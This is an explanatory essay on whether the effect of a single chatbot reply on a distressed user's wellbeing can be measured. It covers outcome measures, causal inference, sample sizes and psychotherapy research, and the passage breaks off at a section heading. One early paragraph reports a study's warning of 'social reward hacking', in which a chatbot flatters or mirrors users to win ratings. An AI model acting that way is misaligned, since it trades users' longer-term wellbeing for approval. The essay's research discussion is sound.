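# Can the Effect of One AI Reply on a User's Wellbeing Be Measured?

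## The question and the outcomes that could answer it

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly to look things up and get work done, but some also turn to them for help with grief, loneliness and panic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, in which one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. About half of American adults use chatbots, so that is roughly one user in five. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, the share is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, had turned to it for emotional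 support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. That study's broader wording probably explains part of why its figure is higher than Pew's.

In a hypothetical case, a woman writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. She says that her partner has moved out, that she has hardly slept for a week and that she does not see how she will get through tomorrow. The chatbot could send either of two replies. Reply A keeps to the subject of the breakup and invites her to say which part of tomorrow frightens her most. Reply B offers a line of sympathy, gives her a helpline number and suggests she call it now. The chatbot sends B. By the next evening she feels better or, in another version, has called the helpline. The question is whether the reply caused that outcome.

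A *reply* is one message from the chatbot to the user, and a *turn* is one user message together with the reply to it. The *history* is everything said in the conversation before a given reply, here perhaps twenty minutes of talk about the breakup. The *policy* is the rule by which the chatbot turns a history into a reply, and it is determined by the chatbot's training, instructions and settings. Fresh and Shin (2026) use nearly the same vocabulary in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* and point out that the user responds to the history as well, including her own part in it. For example, typing that she cannot face tomorrow may make her believe it a little more.

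Nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same woman had the chatbot sent reply A. She may have felt better because she slept, or because a friend called. People also tend to write when they feel worst, and they usually feel better the next day whatever anyone says.

### This person, this kind of reply, this chatbot

"Did the reply do that?" can mean at least three things. It can be about whether this woman would have felt worse the next evening with reply A. It can be about the effect of a kind of reply, in which case the answer is an average across many people in her position. Or it can be about whether people who use the chatbot for a month end up better off than people who use a different one or none.

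These questions can have different answers. Suppose that replies with a helpline number leave seven people in ten a little better and three a little worse, because those three feel brushed off. The average effect is good, but this woman may be one of the three. Similarly, a chatbot can help its users over a month even if many of its individual replies do nothing. Statisticians call the exact form of each question an *estimand*, and each one needs its own kind of study.

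A fair comparison of two chatbots does not show which replies affected the outcome, because users help to write the conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a researcher who assigns two people to the same rude chatbot. One is a 40-year-old therapist, who soon steers the conversation back to civility. The other is a 22-year-old internet troll, who answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Both used the same chatbot, so the conversations differed because of what the two people were like beforehand. Similarly, a distressed user who opens up easily may draw warmer replies and may also tend to recover quickly. Warm replies would then be correlated with recovery even if they contributed nothing to it. This is *confounding*, a false or distorted link between the reply and the outcome that arises because something else affects both.

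### Why developers ask

Developers train chatbots largely on immediate approval. Users or paid graders pick the reply they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. The benefit of a reply, if there is one, may not appear until the next day or the next month. Raters might prefer a reply that agrees with everything the woman says about her partner to one that urges an unwelcome phone call, even if only the second would help her. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) warn of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot flatters or mirrors users in ways that raise its ratings but undermine their longer-term wellbeing. Developers could correct for this by using a later outcome, provided that they can measure it and tie it to the reply that caused it.

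Researchers separate *proximal* outcomes, which they measure minutes or hours after a message, from *distal* ones, which they measure weeks or months later. Other causes have less time to affect proximal outcomes, but these outcomes are less closely related to what people ultimately care about.

### The user's next message

The quickest evidence is the woman's next message. It arrives within seconds or minutes and is free to collect, and software can score its emotional tone. But mood shows only faintly in writing. In *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020), researchers put participants into a happy, sad or neutral state, had them write about 120 words, and scored the texts with six automatic measures. All six separated happy writers from sad ones, by between 0.39 and 0.99 standard deviations (the usual spread of scores between people), but none showed a notable difference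 between happy and neutral writers. A similar tool might detect the woman's mood getting worse but miss it improving from neutral to happy.

Language models read text far better than those older tools, but part of the difficulty lies outside the text. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated how empathic they found each reply in their own conversations with chatbots. A language model's predictions of these ratings matched the right level on a five-level scale about 49% of the time, and their correlation with the real ratings was only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Perceived empathy differs from mood, but the participants' explanations often rested on expectations they had never typed, which even a better model could not read from the text.

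The tone of people's writing can also differ from the mood they report. The pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared a general chatbot with one that taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy. Participants' writing became more positive with the specialised chatbot, but their own mood ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The emoji scale they used to rate their mood may have been too coarse to detect a real change. The chatbot may also have changed how people wrote without changing how they felt, a serious possibility for any program that teaches its users a vocabulary. Phang and colleagues ran 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues over millions of conversations. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as precise readings of single exchanges, which seems right.

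Some users do not write again, and researchers cannot tell why from the log. The woman may have closed the app because she had calmed down and gone to bed, or because the reply was useless to her.

### Mood ratings

The alternative is to ask people how they feel. In *ecological momentary assessment*, a phone prompts them several times a day to rate how they feel at that moment. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* (Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 782 Spanish students, who completed phrases such as "Right now, I feel..." on seven-point scales four times a day for two weeks. The ratings distinguished gloomy students from cheerful ones with excellent reliability, above 0.97. They were much less reliable for tracking changes in one student's mood, with fair to moderate reliability starting at about 0.43.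 At a reliability of 0.43, more than half of the variation in a person's score is noise.

The weaker figure matters here because a reply's effect can only appear as a change in someone's mood. Averaging over many people cancels out the noise. That makes it possible to measure the effect of a kind of reply, but it does little to help measure the effect on this woman.

A rating can in principle register an effect within minutes, but people take time to respond to prompts. The students took a median of 15 minutes, and participants in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of suicidal thoughts, took 38 minutes on average. The students were also prompted only between eight in the morning and ten at night. On that schedule, the woman who wrote at two would not report her mood until at least eight that morning, and her answer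 would also reflect how she had slept. A chatbot could ask her immediately, as Phang and colleagues did after each day's session, but a rating at the end of a session covers every reply in it.

People skip prompts, and more of them as time goes on. In the study of suicidal thoughts the response rate fell from 91% on the first day to 68% on day 21. Whether the silent are the ones who are doing badly is less clear than one might expect:

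- Among the Spanish students, those who had attempted suicide in the previous year had about a quarter of the odds of taking part at all. Students who had suffered sexual assault in that year took part but answered roughly a fifth fewer prompts.
- Among German psychotherapy outpatients, *once they had joined*, earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict a missed prompt, according to *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*.
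- *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* likewise found no link between symptoms of anxiety or depression and the share of prompts that people answered. But participants who vanished before the one-month follow-up had answered 54% of their prompts, against 76% for those who stayed.

These results are compatible. Much of the selection may happen when people decide whether to join a study, and after that, participants who skip today's rating are more likely to be missing next month. The reassuring German result is also limited because it relies on how people felt at earlier prompts, and nobody knows how they felt when they didn't respond.

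### Symptom questionnaires

The standard distal measure is the PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire for depression. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), for a total between 0 and 27. English talking-therapy services count a score of 10 or more as a clinical case.

The questionnaire's two-week look-back makes it a poor measure of the effect of one reply. If the woman fills it in the next evening, nearly all of the period she is describing came before the reply. The first score that covers only the days after the reply comes two weeks later, when sleep, work, friends and, quite possibly, many more replies could also have affected it. Scores taken a week apart also cover overlapping periods. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion chatbots, paired frequent emoji mood reports with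 the PHQ-8, a version without the question on suicidal thoughts, at days 0, 7 and 14. If the study used the standard wording, the day-7 score also covers the week before the study began.

The score also wobbles by itself. Ajele and Idemudia (2025), in *Charting the course of depression care*, pooled eight studies in which people took the PHQ-9 twice and found a retest reliability of 0.82, with large differences between the studies. What that means in points follows from the usual formula for *reliable change*, the smallest difference between two scores that measurement error would rarely produce:

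1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The formula includes a square root because both scores contain error, and it uses 1.96 so that error alone would exceed the threshold about one time in twenty. In one of the trials analysed in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021), patients' scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points at the start. With a reliability of 0.82, the formula gives 1.96 × 5.8 × 0.6, or about 6.8 points. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2024) sets the threshold at 6.

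Patients notice smaller changes than that. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues looked for the drop at which a patient has an even chance of reporting feeling better, and found an average of 3.7 points, or 23% of the starting score. It ranged from zero for people with very mild symptoms to 14 points for those with the most severe. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, found a threshold of about 20% for moderately severe symptoms. So a person can feel a real improvement that the questionnaire cannot distinguish from error in one person's score. Change is easier to detect in a group because errors average out, but a comparison is still needed, because scores in the same study also fell among patients who said they felt about the same. A drop in scores after people use a chatbot could be the same kind of decline rather than an effect of the chatbot.

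Missing answers tend to make a treatment look more effective than it is. NHS England warns that people without a final score have usually improved less, so a service that counts only completed forms overestimates its results. Kounali and colleagues lost more than a quarter of their participants over six weeks and found no link between dropping out and how depressed people had been at the start. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how those people fared afterwards. The English services measure at every session, so there is nearly always a last available score, and they have outcomes for 98.5% of the patients who complete a course of treatment. A chatbot could also ask at every visit, but there would still be no later scores for people who stop visiting.

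### Wellbeing and loneliness scales

Wellbeing questionnaires often cover the same two-week window, and loneliness scales measure something that changes even more slowly, such as how often a person feels left out or short of company. Phang and colleagues used an eight-item loneliness scale at the beginning and end of a 28-day trial in which participants chatted for at least five minutes a day. Any change between the two scores reflects the whole month of conversation, so no analysis of them can show how much one message contributed.

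The choice of scale can also determine whether the result looks good or bad. By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely, but they also socialised less with other people. A developer who recorded only the loneliness score would see a success. The data also have large gaps, since only 981 of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited finished the trial.

### Calls to a helpline

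A call to a helpline either happens or it doesn't, but each way of measuring it has limits. Researchers can ask the woman a few days later, relying on her memory and her willingness to say. The developer can log whether she tapped the number in the chat, which registers within seconds and can be traced to the reply that displayed it. But a tap doesn't show that she spoke to anyone, and the log would miss a call she dialled from another phone. Reply A also contained no number to tap, so a comparison of taps would automatically favour reply B. The helpline's own records show who got through, but where callers are anonymous, matching a call to a chat would require the caller's consent and some form of identification, which is a lot to ask of someone in a crisis.

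Even a perfect record of calls would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer randomly sends reply A to 1,000 users like her and reply B to another 1,000, and within a day 20 of those who received A and 40 of those who received B have called a helpline. Reply B caused the extra calls, but the count doesn't show why. It may have told people who already needed help where to find it. It may also have seemed dismissive, or convinced people that their state was more serious than they had thought, so that they called because they felt worse. A drop in calls would be just as hard to interpret, because the chatbot may have relieved the distress or may have taken the place of a person the user needed.

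A mood rating from the same users would help to tell these apart, but only if it came before the call, because the call itself may change how they feel. Even if a user felt worse, that would not show that the call was a bad outcome. A frightened call at half past two can be the best available result for a woman in danger, but for someone who wanted ten minutes of company, it may mean that the reply alarmed her for nothing. Somebody has to judge how much danger she was in when she wrote before scoring the call as good or bad. Users with no recorded call are even harder to score, because a zero in the data can mean that the user went to sleep, called without leaving a record, or came to harm.

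## What the effect of one reply means and what it takes to detect it

Suppose a researcher had solved the problems of measurement and knew exactly how the woman felt the next evening. She received reply B, with the helpline number, and rates her mood 6 out of 10. The effect of B on her, compared with A, is the difference between that 6 and the rating she would have given after A. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the difference as

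Yt(u) − Yc(u)

where u is one person, t and c are two treatments, and Y is the outcome that each treatment would produce. Only one of the two terms ever becomes a measurement, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A better questionnaire would not help. An effect also exists only relative to an alternative. Reply B might be better for her than A and worse than some third reply, so "did B help?" has no answer until someone says what to compare it with.

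Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that things stay the same. A person who flicks a light switch on and off can compare the two outcomes because the room hardly changes from one minute to the next and the earlier flick has no lasting effect. A researcher could try this with the woman by arranging for reply A the following night. But by then the breakup would be a day older, and she would remember reply B even if the chat were deleted. The second way is to find another woman who had typed much the same things, and assume that the two would have responded identically to the same reply. Scientists make that assumption about carefully prepared laboratory samples, but it is hard to believe about two people in distress.

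The other way is to estimate the average effect across many users instead of the effect on one. If a coin toss decides whether each user receives A or B, the two groups will otherwise differ only by chance, and those chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The difference between the groups' average outcomes then estimates the average effect. The rest of this section is about such averages.

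### What a study can vary

The political scientists Fresh and Shin use a running example of a study of whether rude chatbots change people's attitudes to democracy. They distinguish several effects that such a study might measure, and their definitions apply to emotional support with little change. In the table, E is the average over people, and Y(...) is the outcome a person would have under the conditions in the brackets.

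| Effect of | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Do people given a "supportive" chatbot end up better off than people given the standard one? |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | Does a warmer greeting help? |
| Policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What would happen if the developer replaced one rule for producing replies with another? |
| Message, given the history | E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] | After these twenty minutes of talk, does B leave people better off than A? |
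| Feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does it help to include a helpline number? |
| Cumulative exposure | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | Do ten warm replies do more than two? |

The effect of assignment is the easiest to study because a researcher can randomise it. But assignment often changes several things at once, such as the chatbot's name and greeting as well as its instructions. The measured effect is also an average over everyone in the group, including people who hardly use the chatbot.

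The policy effect is close to what a developer needs to know when choosing which model to release. Randomisation is again nearly enough to estimate it, provided that everyone in a group faces the same policy throughout. The group no longer has a single policy if the developer updates the model in the second week, or if the chatbot uses what it learned from one user's conversation in the next user's. The result is also very coarse, because two policies could produce the same average mood through quite different conversations.

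The effect of an opening message is of limited use here because someone in distress usually writes first, so even the chatbot's first reply depends on what they wrote. Fresh and Shin treat such a reply as an ordinary message within a conversation, with the same difficulties.

### Comparing two replies after the same history

The comparison between A and B is the message effect:

E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)]

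Here H is the history, and a and a′ are the two replies that could follow it. The history stays fixed and only the reply changes. Estimating the effect of this change from data requires three conditions, which Fresh and Shin consider unlikely to hold in ordinary conversations.

*Ignorability given the history* means that, among people with the same history, which reply each person receives is as good as random. Suppose the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and last month the woman told it about a suicide attempt. That memory makes the chatbot more likely to give her the helpline number tonight. The attempt also suggests that she may feel worse than other people tomorrow. A researcher who has only tonight's transcript will find that people who receive the helpline number tend to feel worse the following evening.

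Fresh and Shin seem too pessimistic in expecting the condition to fail for chatbots because users' hidden traits shape what they write, and so what the chatbot answers. In their set-up, the chatbot's reply depends only on the history and chance. The woman's resilience can therefore influence the reply only through words she has typed, and a researcher who has the same words can take them into account. The condition fails when the chatbot has information that the researcher lacks, such as stored memories, the user's location or a warning from a safety filter. It can also fail when the researcher reduces a long transcript to a few scores that leave out something that affected the reply.

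*Consistency* means that "reply B" is a single, well-defined treatment. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that tells two people it understands their concern. This seems sincere after a long and respectful exchange, but patronising after a series of dismissive answers. "That sounds really hard" may likewise comfort someone who has just described her week and irritate someone who has asked twice for practical advice. A detailed enough history can account for these differences, but not for differences outside the chat. If the helpline picks up within a minute on some nights and after forty minutes on others, users who get reply B receive different treatments even though the words are the same.

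*Positivity* means that each reply being compared had some chance of following the conversation history. If a user writes that she has taken an overdose, a well-designed chatbot gives her the emergency number every time. The logs then contain no cases in which it carried on talking without giving the number, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much difference the number made, and nobody should run an experiment that withholds it.

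Positivity also fails because histories hardly ever repeat. If users' messages came in only five kinds, ten messages could still form nearly ten million different sequences, and real messages vary far more than that. After twenty minutes of conversation, there is in practice no second woman with the same history who received reply A.

Researchers can get around this by comparing people whose histories are similar. They might sort conversations by how distressed the user seems and estimate the effect of B separately for low, medium and high distress. Coarser groups contain more people to compare, but those people have less in common, and some of the differences between them may have influenced both the reply and the outcome.

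A researcher can then average the effects over the groups, but the result depends on the share of users in each group. Say that reply B improves mood by 0.2 standard deviations (SD) among highly distressed users and worsens it by 0.05 SD among everyone else. If one user in ten is highly distressed, B lowers average mood by 0.025 SD, but if half are, it raises average mood by 0.075 SD. Two developers with different users could therefore run the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions about B.

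### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Fresh and Shin prove that comparisons of replies suffer from two kinds of bias. One is confounding, which arises because users help to write the history. For example, people who open up easily may draw warmer replies and also recover sooner. In an invented case, a chatbot sends a warm reply to 80 of 100 open users and 40 of 100 guarded ones. The next evening, the open users rate their mood 7 and the guarded users 5, whichever reply they received, so warm replies have no effect. But the users who received warm replies average 6.3 and the others 5.5, so in a simple comparison warmth would appear to raise mood by 0.8 points.

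Holland's algebra shows that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the observed difference between two groups equals the true effect plus the difference they would have shown without the treatment. In this example, that is 0 plus 0.8 points. More data would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not bring it closer to the true effect of 0.

Engineers run into the same problem with other decisions. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends harder questions to a larger model, so a naive comparison of the results makes the larger model look worse. The problem is probably severe for helpline recommendations, because chatbots tend to give them to the people who are doing worst.

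Randomising the replies removes this bias but not the other one, which Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. Reply B contains a phone number and A does not, but B is also shorter, expresses sympathy and asks nothing about tomorrow. If people do better after B in a randomised experiment, B is the better reply *as a whole*, but the experiment does not show that the phone number was responsible. People may have been relieved that the chatbot had stopped asking questions.

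That may not matter to a developer who only wants to choose between these two texts, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to an untested reply, which is nearly always the aim. A researcher can reduce the problem by varying the parts separately, for instance by writing eight replies that cover every combination of including or omitting sympathy, a helpline number and a question. Even then, the parts interact. A helpline number at the end of a reply makes the whole reply seem more serious, and no rewording can prevent that.

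Cumulative exposure has the same problem. The number of warm replies a person receives depends partly on how long they stay, and people who stay for an hour differ from people who leave after two minutes. More warm replies may not be better, either. Fresh and Shin suggest that trust might rise with empathy up to a point, beyond which the empathy seems forced.

Researchers can study a feature indirectly when nobody can assign it directly. A developer could randomly instruct half of its chatbots to be warmer, measure how warm the conversations actually became, and attribute the difference in outcomes to the difference in warmth. Economists call the random instruction an instrument. The method works only if the instruction affects people solely through warmth, which Fresh and Shin doubt with good reason, since warmer chatbots probably also produce longer conversations and more disclosure. The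 instruction must also never make a conversation colder, but some people pull back when a machine is affectionate. Even if these conditions hold, the result applies only to people whose conversations changed because of the instruction.

### Randomising at one turn

The direct solution is to randomise the reply. At a chosen turn, the developer's system checks the history and then picks A or B with equal probability. The woman's traits can no longer influence which reply she receives, so the bias from shared histories disappears at that turn.

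What the experiment estimates is a local effect. Fresh and Shin add a marker, Q, that equals 1 wherever the researchers randomise, and the effect becomes

E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′) | Q = 1]

The part after the bar restricts the average to those points in those conversations. A responsible developer would probably toss the coin only when a user seemed moderately distressed and showed no sign of being in danger. The result would then apply only to moderately distressed users, because the experiment would provide no information about people in danger, for whom the choice of reply matters more.

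The turn at which the reply is randomized also matters. Randomizing at the tenth turn includes only people who are still in the conversation. By then, most of those who found the chatbot useless have left, and so have those who felt better after three replies and stopped.

### The rest of the conversation

The formula for the message effect leaves out the rest of the conversation. After reply B, the woman writes back, the chatbot answers, and the exchange may go on for another half hour. Any effect B has on her mood the next evening comes partly through those later turns.

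Statisticians have worked on this problem for phone apps that send people prompts, such as a suggestion to take a walk. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) defines the effect of one prompt on an outcome at the end of a study. The effect is the average difference in that outcome between sending and not sending the prompt at one moment, when the app follows the study's usual policy before and after.

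Under this definition, the total effect of B on the woman is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. Suppose that B directly lifts her mood the next evening by 0.02 SD. Suppose it also makes her 10 percentage points more likely to mention that she has not slept for a week, and that talking about this raises her mood by 0.3 SD. The indirect effect is then 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03 SD, which is more than half of the total effect of 0.05 SD.

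The total therefore depends on what the chatbot usually does. In one of Qian's examples, prompts lose some of their value when they come in succession, because people tire of them. Suppose a helpline message raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD by itself, but every pair of helpline messages in a row lowers it by 0.04 SD. A message in the middle of a conversation can form a pair with the one before it and with the one after it. If the chatbot sends such messages 20% of the time, the effect of one more is 0.05 − 2 × 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.034 SD. If it sends them 80% of the time, the effect is −0.014 SD, so the same message does harm.

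A reply can also remove opportunities for later replies. In another of Qian's examples, a prompt makes people less likely to be available for the next one, and the benefit they lose as a result is subtracted from the first prompt's effect. If the woman closes the app to call the helpline, the chatbot can't help or harm her any further.

Researchers could choose a different rule for what happens after the reply. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) mentions the effect of sending a prompt now and then nothing for a set number of occasions. That rule makes sense for an app that can stay silent but little sense for a chatbot, because leaving a user's message unanswered is itself a bad treatment. The natural choice for chatbots is therefore to let the usual policy continue. But developers keep changing that policy, so an effect measured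 with last year's model may not hold for its successor. For example, a blunt question may help if patient listening follows and hurt if a list of tips follows.

Later turns do not always dilute an effect, though. In Qian's analysis of HeartSteps, a trial of prompts to be more active, suggestions sent early in the study appeared to influence people's habits at the end more than suggestions sent later did.

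### How many people it takes

The effect of a single reply is probably small, but nobody knows how small. If someone received ten replies a day from a chatbot for 28 days, and their wellbeing ended up 0.28 SD higher than it would have been without it, that would be a respectable result for a month. The average over those 280 replies would be 0.001 SD each. The effects of replies may not simply add up, and some replies surely matter more than others, but an average of about that size is quite possible.

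Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offers a formula that is easy to remember for the size of experiment needed. With the effect d in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people. This gives the experiment 80% power, which means that it will detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. It also assumes the usual 5% level, at which an experiment on a useless reply gives a false alarm one time in twenty.

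The 16 comes from the noise in a comparison of two averages. With n people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. To pass the 5% threshold, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For results to pass it four times out of five, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 / d², which Lehr rounds to 16 / d². Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

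Researchers need fewer people if they measure mood beforehand and adjust for it. Much of the variation in tomorrow's mood comes from differences that already existed today, and adjusting for today's rating removes that part of the noise. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) shows that the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. With r = 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so the experiment needs about half as many people. In the paper's example, a planned arthritis trial needs 64 patients instead of 126.

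A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports 464 such correlations from 20 trials in which patients rated their own health. The average was 0.50, which reduces the required sample size by only a quarter. The table uses the unrounded 15.7.

| Effect of the reply | People per group | With a baseline correlated 0.5 | With a baseline correlated 0.7 |
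|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 118,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 16 million | 12 million | 8 million |

Walters and colleagues examined follow-ups between a week and two years after the start, so the correlation between a mood rating at two in the morning and another the next evening could be higher or lower than theirs. Borm and colleagues point out that several predictors can be combined, so a developer could also use the history to predict how each person will feel. But even with an overall correlation of 0.9, which would be remarkable for mood, detecting the effect in the bottom row would still take about 3 million people per group. Asking for a rating just before the reply also interrupts someone in distress, and the rating becomes part of the history.

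Lehr's formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user calls a helpline. In the previous section's imagined experiment, each group had 1,000 users, and 2% called after reply A and 4% after reply B. Detecting that doubling with 80% power takes about 1,160 users per group, so the experiment would be slightly too small. If reply B raised calls from 2% to only 2.2%, each group would need about 82,000 users.

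A large developer has enough conversations for the first two rows of the table, and perhaps for the third, but outcomes are harder to collect because most users will never fill in a rating the next day. Missing ratings can also bias the comparison. Suppose that reply B has no effect on anyone's mood but annoys an extra 1% of users, who then ignore the follow-up question, and that these users would have scored 1 SD below average. Their absence raises the average of those who remain by 0.01 SD. This bias is as large as the effect in the middle row, and adding users won't remove it. For effects this small, differences in who answers may well be a bigger obstacle than sample size.

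### The Facebook experiment

One famous experiment had almost exactly the size given in the middle row. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer posts containing a positive word, and another saw fewer containing a negative word. Facebook hid each such post from a given viewing with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For two control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in people's own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once.

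People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words (by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 SD) and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words (by 0.02 SD) and slightly more positive ones (by 0.008 SD).

The paper reports that negative words rose by 0.001 SD in the first group, and it repeats that figure to argue that even tiny effects matter on Facebook's scale. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.01. The test statistic printed beside it, 2.71, implies an effect of about 0.01 with groups of this size, and the same calculation reproduces the paper's other three effects. An experiment with 155,000 people per group would miss a true effect of 0.001 SD more than nine times out of ten.

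Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook*, considers the impact of a 0.02 SD effect on users' behaviour negligible. Kramer, in a post quoted by Pew Research Center, put the effect at one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week. Kramer's paper argues that small effects add up over hundreds of millions of users. Both points are correct, and a chatbot developer is in the same position, since a choice between two replies may hardly matter to any one user but still matter in total. But the total matters only if people's moods changed, and Facebook measured only their words, which are weak evidence of mood.

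The analysis also left out people who posted nothing that week. This could matter because the experiment changed how much people wrote, with those who saw fewer positive posts writing 3.3% fewer words than their controls. If the experiment also changed who posted at all, that could explain part of the difference in tone, as in the example of the annoyed users. The paper does not rule this out.

The experiment is better known for the dispute over consent than for its results. According to *Bit by Bit*'s *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outsiders had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Kramer and his two co-authors had written that accepting Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where his co-authors worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not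 apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

The journal, PNAS, kept the paper in print but then published an expression of concern by its editor-in-chief, Verma. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, he accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. But he was concerned that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

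An experiment on replies to people in distress would raise the same objections more strongly. Facebook hid posts that users could still find on their friends' pages, whereas a chatbot developer would be changing what it tells someone in distress. Asking for consent would help address these objections, but it could make the results harder to interpret. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and knowing that a sympathetic message could be part of an experiment may change how participants take it.

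### Rare replies with large effects

Single replies may matter even if their average effect is 0.001 SD, so developers can't dismiss them on the basis of that average alone. It could mean that every reply helps by 0.001 SD, or that 999 replies in a thousand do nothing and one changes how a person feels by a full standard deviation. As Holland notes, an average of such uneven effects may be irrelevant to any one person.

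Averages can also hide harm. Suppose half of users feel better the next day after reply A and 60% after reply B. These figures would appear if B helped 10% of users and harmed nobody, but also if it helped 50% and harmed 40%. A larger experiment could not tell the two apart, because nobody's outcome can be observed after both replies. It can only compare averages within smaller groups, as Holland suggests. If B does worse than A among people who live alone, for example, it harms some of them.

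If only one reply in a thousand has an effect, and that effect is a full standard deviation, an experiment on all replies needs 16 million people per group, while an experiment on only the moments that matter needs about 16. But those moments are hard to identify beforehand. A developer who tested a thousand kinds of moment at the 5% level would get about 50 false positives even if no reply had any effect, and would have to check every promising result on new users.

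Clinicians could suggest which moments to study, and their first suggestions would probably include those when a user mentions suicide or describes violence at home. Developers have the least freedom to randomize replies at these moments. It might be acceptable to compare two careful replies that both give the emergency number, but not to withhold the number from half of the users to measure its effect.

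## Studies of what therapists say and how clients fare

Psychotherapy researchers have tried for decades to find out which statements help clients, and their usual method is the *process-outcome study*. It relates what happens in sessions to how clients do later, in three steps:

1. The researchers transcribe recordings of the sessions.
2. Trained raters give each utterance a code from a fixed list. "What was that like for you?" is an open question, "You felt let down" is a reflection, and "You expect your boss to abandon you, as your father did" is an interpretation.
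3. The researchers count the codes for each client and correlate the counts with an outcome, such as the fall in a depression score over the treatment.

The second step takes so much work that most studies have been small. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy*, a research agenda for treating depression, recommends that separate groups of experts rate the techniques, the changes in the client and the quality of the therapy. It acknowledges that rating every session is a tremendous amount of work.

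### What raters found by hand

*Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) reviewed studies that coded therapists' words from transcripts and also measured patients' symptoms or their relationship with the therapist. Only ten studies, with 121 patients in total, met the criteria. The studies used twelve coding systems, and no two studies shared one.

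Supportive and exploratory statements tended to go with improvement, and controlling or challenging ones with poor results. But the findings conflict on important points. Interpretations were more frequent in the cases that went badly among six depressed clients in emotion-focused therapy, but in the cases that went well among patients in psychoanalysis. In a comparison of two patients, a controlling therapist was associated with the worse result, while in the largest study, with 40 patients, some directive behaviour was associated with a reduction in symptoms.

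Some of this disagreement is probably chance. One study of eight patients found a correlation of 0.65 between open questions and symptom reduction. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative link to a very strong positive one. The studies also tested many codes, some of which will correlate with the outcome by chance.

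Kadur and colleagues conclude that whether a therapist's statement goes with a good or bad outcome depends on the patient and the situation. They rated most of the studies as high in quality, but they had removed the questions about random assignment and blinding from their checklist because those apply only to experiments.

In a larger synthesis of 43 samples, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott and colleagues (2023) found virtually no relation between the presence of empathic reflections and how well things went in the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. They suggest that researchers instead study whether a reflection responds to an opening the client has given, and whether the therapist adjusts when the client rejects it.

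### Coding by machine

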